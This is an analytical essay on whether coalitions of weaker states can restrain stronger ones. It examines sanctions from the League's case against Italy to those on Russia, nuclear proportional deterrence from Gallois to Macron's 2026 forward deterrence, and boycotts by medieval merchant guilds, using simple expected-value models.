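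In November 1935, after Italy invaded Ethiopia, most members of the League of Nations stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods, and selling it arms and certain raw materials such as rubber and tin. They went on selling it oil and coal. Britain also kept open the Suez Canal, through which Italian troops sailed to the war. The British and French governments wanted Italy's help against Germany, and the Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini, had let them know that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. In December their foreign ministers drafted a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but it leaked, and public anger in Britain put an end to it.

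Italy lost much of its export trade and a large part of its gold reserves. Among the sanctioning states, Yugoslavia suffered most, because it had sent about a fifth of its exports to Italy. The Covenant had provided for such losses. *Between War and Words* (Connolly, 2023) quotes the part of Article 16 in which members promised to share the losses from sanctions and to support one another against retaliation. These promises were meant to lower both c and r in the participation condition, b > c + r.

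Connolly also describes a 1926 Finnish proposal that the League support small states under attack with arms subsidies and loan guarantees. The economist John Maynard Keynes had advised the League that helping the injured state would work better than punishing the aggressor, partly because aid was harder to mistake for an act of war. The plan never came into force, and in 1936 the League's Assembly turned down Ethiopia's request for a loan.

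Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League ended its sanctions in July. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. This was probably an exaggeration, since the League's experts had estimated in February 1936 that an embargo would take about three months to work, and would work only if the United States, which had never joined the League, did not sell Italy more oil than usual. An embargo imposed with the other sanctions in November 1935 might therefore have worked in time, but one imposed in February would have been too late.

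The failure also reduced the League's ability to act again. In July 1936 seven smaller European states, including Sweden and Switzerland, declared that they no longer felt fully bound by Article 16. Britain and France had spared Italy the harshest sanctions partly to keep it from moving closer to Germany, but it did so anyway.

### Nicaragua and the veto

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in 1984 the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua could not punish a country with more than a thousand times its economic output, so it went to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and withdrew from the case. On 27 June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs,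 and that it must stop and pay compensation.

The International Court of Justice has no means of enforcing its judgments. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. In October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance with the court's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment.

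The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 for a non-binding resolution calling for compliance. The United States paid no compensation, and its Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. Congress stopped military aid in 1988 after a scandal over secret funding. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, withdrew the claim for compensation.

Without the United States' veto, Nicaragua would have had a binding demand but probably no one willing to enforce it. The vetoed resolution did not propose sanctions, and although any of the 94 states could have imposed its own, none tried to organise a coalition to do so.

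The veto, however, makes the Council useless against its own permanent members. Connolly notes that in its first 45 years the Council imposed sanctions only twice, on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa in 1977, neither of which was a great power.

### Russia since 2014

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014. The United States and the EU at first imposed mainly travel bans and asset freezes on individuals. *Discriminatory coercion* (Schneider, Weber and Invernizzi, 2025) calls this "dilution", a punishment too light for the offence. Stronger sanctions on Russian banks and oil technology followed that summer, after a Russian-made missile brought down an airliner over eastern Ukraine. Russia responded by banning most food imports from the sanctioning states. It kept Crimea, and in the following years Europe bought more of its gas.

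After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 141 states condemned Russia in the UN General Assembly, but only about forty imposed sanctions. These states froze some $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main system for international payment messages, and stopped selling Russia advanced technology. The EU later banned most imports of Russian oil.

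EU imports from Russia fell from over €160 billion in 2021 to about €36 billion in 2024. Russia retaliated by cutting gas deliveries, and in August 2022 European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. The damage to Russia was smaller than many had expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by less than 2%. It then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, largely because of military spending, and by about 1% in 2025, when Russia's oil and gas revenue dropped by roughly a quarter.

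Russia also found other customers. Its trade with China rose from $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. India, which had bought little Russian oil before the war, came to get more than a third of its imported oil from Russia. At the end of 2025, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine and the war continued. Ukraine's army, using foreign weapons and money, did far more than sanctions to stop Russia from taking the rest. This supports Keynes's advice to help the victim. Russia's nuclear weapons deterred other states from joining the fighting.

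Many governments that condemned the invasion had practical reasons not to impose sanctions, including trade, arms, energy and food. Yueyao Zhang's *Summoning Solidarity Through Sanctions* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022) adds legal reasons. No binding rule obliges a state to join sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered, and a state that freezes the property of private Russians without evidence that would stand up in its own courts may have to compensate them. The United States, Britain, Japan and others had also weakened their own case by objecting, as Russia did not, when UN legal experts proposed to recognise a general duty to help end the gravest breaches of international law.

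A coalition could instead threaten states that refuse to join. In August 2025, for example, the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Zhang had warned that such threats may violate international law, which forbids coercing a state over matters it is free to decide. A coalition that uses them to enforce a norm against coercion may therefore be breaking that norm.

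### Europe and its unused instrument

In July 2025, under threat of higher American tariffs, the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States and then suspended its €93 billion package of retaliatory tariffs. Cecilia Malmström, a former EU trade commissioner, said on a panel summarised in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* that she would have supported a limited response. After the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, the EU had targeted Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles, which sent Washington a political signal at little cost to European consumers.

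The EU had a stronger option in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. It lets the EU respond to coercion with tariffs and with limits on services, investment and access to public contracts. The European Parliament called for its use during the Greenland dispute, as Denar.mk reports, but the EU has never used it.

One obstacle, as GTPO explains, is that a qualified majority of EU member states must agree that coercion is taking place before they decide on any countermeasure. Governments that fear retaliation can therefore block the process before the other side faces any penalty. Twelve of the 27 members do not appear in GTPO's record of past coercion. GTPO proposes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, should decide whether coercion has occurred, while the member states keep control over the response.

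In October 2026, France and Germany went further and proposed that the Commission could start countermeasures unless a qualified majority voted to stop them. A government's abstention, which now makes action less likely, would then help it go ahead. The proposal would not make retaliation less damaging. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026) shows that Beijing was threatening to retaliate before the Commission had made a formal proposal.

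Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, think the existing instrument against coercion is powerful enough and the main question is whether governments will agree to use it. On 9 October 2026 China agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to Europe, which they attribute to dialogue backed by credible leverage, but China's large trade surplus with the EU remained. The EU could impose serious costs on either great power, but its members disagree about whether doing so is worth the likely retaliation.

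### When does the target retaliate?

The fear of retaliation has some basis. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, studied 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which states threatened or imposed sanctions. In 21% of the sanctions, the target's economy was larger than the sanctioning states' economies combined. Mertens counted a countersanction whenever the target imposed its own sanctions on a sanctioning state within a year. The table gives the estimated chance of a countersanction.

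| Sanctioning side's economy | No international organisation backs the sanctions | One does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Weakness makes retaliation about twelve times as likely, but only when no international organisation supports the sanctions. Mertens gives two explanations. An organisation helps its members coordinate, and its support is a warning that more of them may join if the target retaliates. Its approval also makes the sanctions look legitimate, so retaliation would damage the target's reputation.

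In a trade dispute over meat labels, Canada and Mexico got the United States to change its law, although the American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined. The United States required shops to show where meat came from. In 2015 the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions in response. The United States did not retaliate, and Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork. The stakes were much lower than in a war.

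Mertens's estimates could be biased, because international organisations do not choose at random which sanctions to support and may prefer cases in which retaliation is unlikely anyway. Mertens tried to correct for this with a model that also predicts which sanctions gain their support, and the result held. But the main estimates rest on only 73 countersanctions. Weak states are also less likely to carry out their threats, so the 12.2% probably understates the risk for a typical weak state. Finally, the figures measure only how often targets retaliated, but r in the participation condition also depends on how much the retaliation hurts.

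A great power can also disable the institution that protects its challengers. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A state that loses at the first stage can now appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, so its opponent may never receive permission to retaliate.

### Why a coalition can do worse than a single state

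*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) starts from the surprising fact that statistical studies had not found sanctions to be more effective when more states join. Several had even found that the most successful sanctions involved the least cooperation. Connolly, by contrast, concludes from history that broad and unified coalitions matter most for success.

Drezner considered three explanations. Governments might seek allies mainly in disputes where the target was least likely to give way. They might have to appeal to a grand principle to win those allies, which would make compromise with the target impossible. Or the coalition might form easily and then fall apart. The data did not support the first two. For example, cooperation was not more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and sanctions over violated sovereignty did not last longer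 than others.

The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union illustrates the third explanation. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the other main exporters promised in January 1980 not to take advantage of the embargo. Days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then began to sell more too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and in 1981 President Reagan lifted the embargo. Drezner calls this kind of withdrawal *backsliding*. As when Savoy left the Nine Years' War, one departure makes the next more likely, and a target that expects this has a reason to wait.

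Drezner tested the idea on 110 cases between 1914 and 1990. The table gives Drezner's estimates of how cooperation changed the target's concessions compared with one state acting alone. The estimates are in the units of the statistical model, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

| Cooperation from other states | No international organisation backs the sanctions | One does |
|---|---|---|
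| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | +0.5 |

When states imposed sanctions without an international organisation, each additional degree of cooperation made the outcome worse for them. With an organisation, cooperation helped, but a coalition did better than a single state only when cooperation was at least modest. Large ad hoc coalitions did more economic damage to the target, but by Drezner's estimates this offset only about a quarter of the loss from cooperating without an organisation. Targets conceded less despite the greater damage, which suggests that they expected the sanctions to end.

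According to Drezner, international organisations can help keep a sanctions coalition together by paying wavering members to stay, reassuring each member that the others are holding firm, and giving governments an argument against domestic companies that want to resume trade. He does not think they work mainly by punishing members who leave, because a coalition that threatens this often has no reason to carry out the threat once a member has left.

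The statistical evidence is thin, since only ten of the 110 cases involved significant cooperation. The League had international backing and widespread cooperation against Italy, but it still failed because its members left oil out of the sanctions. Drezner's theory explains whether a coalition stays together, but a coalition can stay together while imposing only weak sanctions.

Most of the sanctions on Russia come from a group of states with no single organisation behind it, but the EU holds much of the group together. EU members must unanimously renew the main economic sanctions every six months, and they did so through 2025. To get that unanimity, the EU had to exempt pipeline oil for Hungary and others. In December 2025 the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, so that a single government could no longer release them by blocking renewal.

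### Are sanctions that fail still worth imposing?

Supporters of sanctions on great powers can point to benefits even when the target does not give way. Sanctions reduce what the target can spend on its next violation. They may also deter other states by raising their estimates of p and H in the deterrence condition, pH > G. The light response to Crimea gave governments little reason to expect severe sanctions for a larger invasion, but they have had much more reason to expect them since 2022. Nobody can count the invasions this has prevented, but another war would do so much harm that even a small reduction in its likelihood could justify the sanctions.

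The main reply is that sanctions depend too much on who the violator is. Schneider and colleagues looked at 5,077 cases, each covering one possible target in one year between 1989 and 2015. The EU had sanctions in place in 438 of them and the United States in 901. They then estimated how the EU and the United States would have treated each country if they had responded only to violations. By this estimate, the EU should have sanctioned Russia in 22 years when it did not, and the United States sanctioned Cuba for 24 years without sufficient cause. American sanctions on China were also repeatedly too weak.

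It is less clear whether senders go easier on strong states simply because they are strong. Schneider and colleagues report in their summary that the EU imposes lighter sanctions on economically powerful targets, but in their full model neither a target's income per person nor its trade with the EU had a significant effect on the severity of sanctions. Income per person is also a poor measure of power, since China's was low for most of the period. The evidence is clearer that the EU, and especially the United States, were less likely to sanction countries that bought more of their exports.

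Bâli argues in *Weapons Against the Weak* that sanctions work when the target is much weaker than the states imposing them. The broadest sanctions have fallen on Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, whose economies are small enough that sanctioning them costs the senders little. Sanctions on Russia, by contrast, disrupted food and energy supplies worldwide, including for the states that imposed them. On this view, sanctions are mainly a way for strong states to impose their preferences on weak ones, and they become less effective as rivals such as China grow.

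Selective enforcement weakens deterrence of both allies and rivals. In the earlier example, an 80% chance of losing 100 deterred a target that would gain 60 by breaking a rule. An ally that expects only a 10% chance of sanctions has an expected loss of 10, so it breaks the rule. A rival that expects a 50% chance of sanctions even if it complies raises its risk by only 30 percentage points when it breaks the rule. This adds 30 to its expected loss, which is also too little to deter it. Punishing a rival that has kept the rule can therefore weaken deterrence as much as sparing an ally that has broken it.

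Connolly proposes that a large group of states agree in advance to impose sanctions for violations of a few widely accepted rules when the Security Council is blocked. Fixing the rules beforehand would leave less room for favouritism, and a broad membership would make it harder for the target to find other suppliers. But each member would still have to carry out sanctions against its own allies and best customers.

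Weaker states have asked for a rule against economic coercion before. Bâli recounts that in 1968 and 1969, during negotiations on the treaty that governs other treaties, nineteen newly independent states proposed that any treaty obtained by economic or political pressure should be invalid. The United States, Britain and other Western countries rejected the idea, and the conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead. In 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, condemned economic coercion in a message aimed mainly at China.

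## Can the weak deter the strong by threatening unacceptable damage?

Trade sanctions have rarely cost a great power enough to make it give up a war. A state can threaten much greater losses with nuclear weapons, which it can build without a large economy. *Proportional deterrence* is the theory that a weak state can use such a threat to hold off a far stronger one. For this to work, Hyland (1985) writes in *French Nuclear Forces*, the damage the weak state could do must outweigh what the strong state would gain by conquering it.

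The theory that the weak can deter the strong is French. In 1953 and 1954 Colonel Pierre Gallois worked at NATO headquarters on plans to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet bloc's larger armies. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d’une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) recounts that in May 1956 he explained the theory to Charles de Gaulle, then out of office. De Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

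According to a sceptical review of his book in *Kirkus Reviews*, Gallois defined deterrence as the value of the weapons multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them, which is the product pH in the deterrence condition, pH > G. He also thought that G was small. He reckoned that French bombers could destroy ten Soviet cities even on pessimistic assumptions, and that France was not worth that much to the Soviet Union. The U.S. Naval Institute's *French Navy New Raison d’être* (1975) describes similar reasoning among French officers who studied the idea of a bomb in 1952. They believed that a few weapons would be enough because France was only a "limited stake" on the world chessboard.

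### Hurting without winning

Suppose a strong state would gain 50 by conquering a weak one, and the weak state could do 500 in damage in return. If the strong state thinks there is a 20% chance of retaliation, its expected loss is 100, twice the gain, so the threat should deter it. Any chance above 10% would be enough.

This calculation does not depend on the attacker's share of all resources. An attacker that held 95% of them and was certain to win the war would still expect to lose more than it gained. The balance-of-power models assumed that winners lose nothing. When the losers can do great damage, holding a majority of resources no longer protects the attacker, because the weak can deter it without being able to defeat it.

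Kenneth Waltz drew a stronger conclusion in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), arguing that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of his later work, quotes his claim that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one". He thought comparing the sizes of arsenals was pointless if neither state could be confident of destroying the other's weapons first. This reasoning leads to a policy of *minimum deterrence*, in which a state builds only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage after being attacked.

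The formula doesn't quite support Waltz. If the weak state could do damage of 5,000 instead of 500, a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter, so a larger arsenal would help a state whose threats others doubt. Waltz's claim holds only if leaders see little difference between a catastrophe and a larger one, which is plausible but hard to test.

France has sized its force in Waltz's way. The Ministère des Armées' official brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, rejects matching other arsenals and says that France cut its own in 2008 to fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War peak. The United States and Russia each have about 1,700 warheads deployed, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*. In a speech on 2 March 2026, printed as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*,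 President Macron repeated that France does not need to match other arsenals, but does need any adversary, or combination of adversaries, to be certain of suffering damage from which it would not recover. He still ordered an increase in warheads, partly because adversaries' defences were improving and partly because several adversaries might act together.

British planners tried to work out how much damage would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a campaign group's history, cites a military study's estimate that Britain would need several hundred weapons to make the Soviet Union break down. The government never sought that many. In 1962 its Joint Intelligence Committee set two lower standards, the destruction of five cities or of twenty, with Moscow on both lists. RUSI's *Britain’s Deterrent and the ‘Moscow Criterion’* explains that the ability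 to hit Moscow with near certainty became known as the "Moscow criterion" and dominated British planning in the 1960s and 1970s.

The five-city standard rested on the idea that a British strike the Soviet Union could survive might still make it fall behind its main rival, the United States. This reasoning works only against a target that has a rival. A predominant state might lose five cities and still be stronger than everyone else combined, so a coalition facing one would have to threaten something the target values for its own sake. A ruler safe in a bunker may value cities less than planners assume.

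### Can the weapons survive an attack?

The threat fails if the target can destroy the weak state's weapons before the weak state uses them. The chance of retaliation, p, is the chance that enough weapons survive and can reach their targets, multiplied by the chance that the leaders then decide to use them. If the 20% in the example is only the chance that the leaders decide to retaliate, and the weapons have a 40% chance of surviving, p falls to 8%. The expected loss is then 40, less than the prize of 50, so the strong state attacks.

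However, a disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Forsyth (2012) points out in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* that a state with 100 weapons that loses half of them in a surprise attack can still strike about 50 times. Even ten weapons are hard to eliminate. If they are hidden separately and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. At 99%, that chance drops to about 10%, so a moderate improvement in the attacker's methods can make a large difference to a small arsenal.

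France and Britain rely on submarines for this reason. France has kept at least one armed submarine at sea at all times since 1972. A submarine is very hard to find, but an attacker who found one would destroy all the weapons on board. Macron said that a single French submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War.

Some scholars dispute the assumption that hidden forces stay hidden. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites Austin Long, Brendan Green, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that states have kept trying to find and destroy their rivals' weapons. Long and Green showed that the United States had some success in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles and better sensors have since made both hardening and hiding less reliable. These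 advances favour rich states, which can afford the satellites, sensors and submarines needed to find hidden weapons. A weak state can move its weapons more often or add hiding places, but one new method of detection might expose all its weapons at once.

Weapons that survive an attack must also get through the target's defences. By the 1970s British officials feared that Soviet missile defences around Moscow could stop the warheads of Polaris, the submarine missile Britain had bought from the United States. The Americans could have overwhelmed those defences with numbers, but Britain could count on having only one submarine ready. One of Henry Kissinger's aides wrote that the British wanted to be sure of penetrating the defences in an "extreme 'go it alone scenario'", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Britain eventually spent about £1 billion upgrading Polaris.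 The minimum size of a deterrent is therefore not fixed, because the target can raise it by building defences.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Retaliation would probably lead the strong state to destroy the weak one. The expected loss r in the participation condition, b > c + r, is then the whole country, while b is small because the threat has already failed to prevent the attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces lacked credibility, among other faults.

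One answer is that p can be low. The strong state in the example must be more than 90% sure that the weak one will back down, and few leaders would bet their cities on such a judgment. Retaliation may also happen without a deliberate decision. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn’t Matter* (2026), which argues that deterrence needs a survivable force, not a superior one, mentions a crisis in which one individual, outside any head of state's control, decided whether a nuclear weapon would be used. This risk makes a threat easier to believe, but it is also a good reason to fear relying on one.

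A state can also decide beforehand whether to retaliate. Every new British prime minister writes secret letters to the submarine commanders, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Retaliating then would save nothing, but a potential attacker cannot rule out that a commander would carry out an order to do it.

A threat of massive damage is most credible against attacks that would end the weak state's existence. If an attacker has already destroyed the state, r is close to zero, because there is little left to lose. If the attacker has seized only one island, r is enormous and the threat is hard to believe.

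A threat of unacceptable damage is also less credible when made on behalf of another state. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* reports that Gallois thought no state could protect another this way, because no aggressor would take its threats seriously. In 1961 de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and got no reply. Gallois concluded that France needed its own weapons.

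### Several deciders instead of one

Britain stayed in the American alliance but used a related argument. Jinks's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* recounts the case that Michael Quinlan, a leading official in British nuclear policy, made for Britain as a "second centre" of decision. Even if Soviet leaders convinced themselves that an American president would not risk his own cities for Europe, they would have to make the same bet about a British prime minister, whose country was much closer to the danger. Britain formally assigns its submarine weapons to NATO but has kept a separate set of national targets, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

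Suppose a coalition has three members, each able to do damage of 500 and each 20% likely to retaliate, independently of the others. The chance that none retaliates is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one does is about 49%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities of retaliation, on the cautious assumption that a second or third retaliation adds nothing to the damage.

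| Chance that each member retaliates | Expected damage from one member | Chance that at least one of three retaliates | Expected damage from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 49% | 244 |
| 10% | 50 | 27% | 136 |
| 5% | 25 | 14% | 71 |
| 3% | 15 | 9% | 44 |

When the prize is worth 50, one member with a 5% chance of retaliating does not deter the stronger agent, but three such members do. The members don't have to be brave or agree on anything. Such a coalition avoids much of the trouble that broke up the alliances against Louis XIV, because a member that makes a separate peace removes only its own share of the risk.

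This result assumes that the members decide independently. If all three follow the same leader, or would hold back for the same reason, the chance that at least one retaliates falls towards that of a single member. Hoell (2026) bases the modern case for second centres on the judgment that an adversary might be able to deter one nuclear ally but not both, but the same threat might frighten both. Members may also leave the dangerous decision to each other. If having two partners lowers each member's chance of retaliating from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the three retaliates is 14%, lower than for one member alone.

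More deciders also raise the risk of a mistaken launch. If each of three has a 1% chance of launching wrongly in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 3%, and the target's response could fall on all of them. Hoell discusses letting one or a few more allies acquire nuclear weapons, but calls it highly debatable whether this could be done without others following, and expects it to seriously damage the rules against nuclear proliferation.

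### The European debate of 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection have revived these questions in Europe. In July 2025 Britain and France declared they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. A British defence minister, Luke Pollard, later said that two decision-making centres working together could complicate an adversary's calculations, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*.

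In his March 2026 speech Macron went further and announced "forward deterrence". The Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) reports that France would let allies join its nuclear exercises and might temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft on their territory. Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* later reported that ten countries had joined, including Britain, Germany, Poland and the Nordic states. Italy declined, and the group did not include the three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia. In July a French Rafale, a nuclear-capable jet, spent time at a German air base (Höller 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

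The plan mainly helps the aircraft survive an attack, because spreading them over the continent would give an attacker more places to search. Macron compared them to submarines that vanish into the ocean. The French president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Macron refused to give allies a strict guarantee because he thought one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable. In the terms of the example, forward deterrence tries to raise the chance that France would retaliate for an attack on its neighbours.

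Russia may not believe in that chance. Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel argued that France's threat is more credible than the American one because France is on the same continent as its allies. Nicole Grajewski, a Russia specialist, said Russia was paying attention, but it was unclear whether Moscow thinks France would risk Paris for Warsaw. The 2027 French presidential election adds another doubt, since Marine Le Pen, who led the polls, had been friendly to Vladimir Putin. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the French plan as valuable but argues that its success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, said the French plan was probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection.

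### What the threat leaves undeterred

Small violations can be hard to deter, because in practice p shrinks along with G. Suppose the strong state wants something worth only 5. A 1% chance of losing 500 would be enough to stop it, but it may see only a half-percent chance that anyone would start a nuclear war over so little, and go ahead. It can then take a prize of 50 in ten such steps, with a total expected damage of about 25. Taking everything at once would have meant an expected damage of 100.

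Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* likewise says that a deterrent must be proportional to what is at stake, and so cannot consist of nuclear weapons alone. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Macron noted that salvos of missiles had hit nuclear-armed states in the months before his speech, and he wants European countries to build conventional defences against such attacks. The United States also threatened nuclear-armed France and Britain, among other countries, with tariffs over Greenland.

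Some British analysts would fill the gap with smaller nuclear weapons. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* argues that Britain lacks a "rung" below all-out retaliation and should have its own weapon for limited strikes. French doctrine rejects graduated nuclear war and allows only a single warning strike, to show that the conflict has changed in nature. A smaller weapon makes a threat easier to believe in a limited conflict, but it also makes it easier to start using nuclear weapons, after which the stronger side can use more of them.

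North Korea is the clearest case of a very weak state with such a deterrent. Its economy is about a thousandth the size of America's. It first tested a nuclear device in 2006, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. In 2025 outside analysts estimated that it had about fifty warheads, and Macron described its forces as expanding rapidly. Nobody has invaded it. North Korean officials have contrasted their country with Libya, whose ruler gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support.

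But nuclear weapons do not explain everything. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor and did not, although North Korea had yet to test a bomb. Its artillery could already do terrible damage to Seoul, the South Korean capital, and it has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. North Korea's ability to do damage without nuclear weapons may have protected it for decades.

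The arsenal has not freed North Korea from punishment either. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006 and by the end of 2017 had banned most of the country's exports. North Korea has also used the arsenal's protection to break rules. In 2010 it shelled a South Korean island, killing four people, and an international investigation found that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46. South Korea's response was limited. A deterrent protects whoever holds it, so a coalition that wants to punish a weak aggressor may be in the position of the strong state in the example.

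### Does the larger arsenal win?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) found that in 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win the dispute. This is evidence against Waltz's claim that the size of arsenals hardly matters. Kroenig describes a crisis as a contest in which both sides let the risk of war rise until one gives way. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk, so its opponent is more likely to back down. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that states with nuclear superiority are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

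The 52 pairings come from only 20 crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates in those crises. The advantage appears only after Kroenig's statistical model adjusts for other factors. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and found that the result disappeared under reasonable changes to the coding or the model. They point instead to forces that can survive an attack, as Waltz would expect. Charles Glaser, in an H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly roundtable, objected that Kroenig had not overcome the older argument that relative losses matter little when both sides face destruction.

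Sechser and Fuhrmann collected a larger set of cases, 210 threats to use military force unless the other side made a demanded change. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, gives the success rates.

| Who made the threat | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
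| Nuclear states facing an opponent without them | 16% |
| Comparison group for that case, states without nuclear weapons | 33% |

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, and that using them to punish a refusal would do the coercer too much harm, but that they may still deter. If so, they help defenders more than coercers, which is good news for a norm against coercion. Nuclear states' coercive threats succeeded only ten times in about 50 attempts. That is too few cases to show that the weapons made the threats less effective, but it is evidence against a large advantage for nuclear coercers.

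Success rates can also mislead because strong states may ask for more. In an illustration published by Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of a disputed good and weak states demand 30%. Each gets its way half the time, but the strong states gain three times as much. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, add that states tend to avoid crises they expect to lose. The crises that still occur are between well-matched opponents, so their outcomes are weak evidence of the effect of arsenals. Downes and Glaser expect the balance of weapons to matter more when a demand surprises the other side, which then has no chance to stay out of the crisis. By their count, 30% of all nuclear threats that make demands succeed.

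*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the studies disagree partly because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which cases are chosen. None of the studies comes close to showing that a larger arsenal lets a state conquer a weaker one that can still strike back. The dispute is about smaller demands that would leave the weaker state in existence, and its arsenal is much less certain to protect it against those.

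## Can the weak discipline the strong by refusing to deal with it?

A coalition too weak to defeat a target or do it much damage may still have something the target wants. Foreign merchants in medieval Europe were in this position. A ruler could rob any trader who brought goods to his city, and the merchants could seldom use force against him, because castles and walls favored defenders and distant ports were hard to attack. In about 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an Englishman of not repaying a loan. The English merchants dragged the accuser and five others from their lodgings, beat them and put them in the stocks, then beat and robbed the other Flemings.

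Long-distance trade grew anyway. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) attribute part of this growth to the *merchant guild*, an organisation that supervised a town's merchants abroad. A guild could order all its members to stop trading with a ruler who had mistreated any of them.

### Why one merchant's boycott is worthless

In their model, a large number of merchants can visit a city every year. The city charges a toll on their goods and spends part of it on protecting them. It can cheat a merchant by taking the toll and withholding the protection, and a cheated merchant can refuse to come back.

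That refusal matters while trade is small. As more merchants arrive, each newcomer adds less value because he takes more of his business from the others. When trade reaches its most valuable level, the last merchant adds nothing. Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, proves that merchants acting alone cannot protect themselves at this level, however high the toll or patient the city.

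Suppose x merchants bring trade worth 200x − x²/10 a year, which peaks at 100,000 when there are 1,000 merchants. The city charges a toll of 10% of the value of trade and spends 5% of that value on protection. It values income at 80% of what the same income would be worth a year earlier, so a steady income that starts next year is worth four times its yearly amount.

| Merchants trading | City's gain from cheating one | Later loss if only he stays away | Later loss if everyone does |
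|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 36 | 3,800 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 20 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 20,000 |

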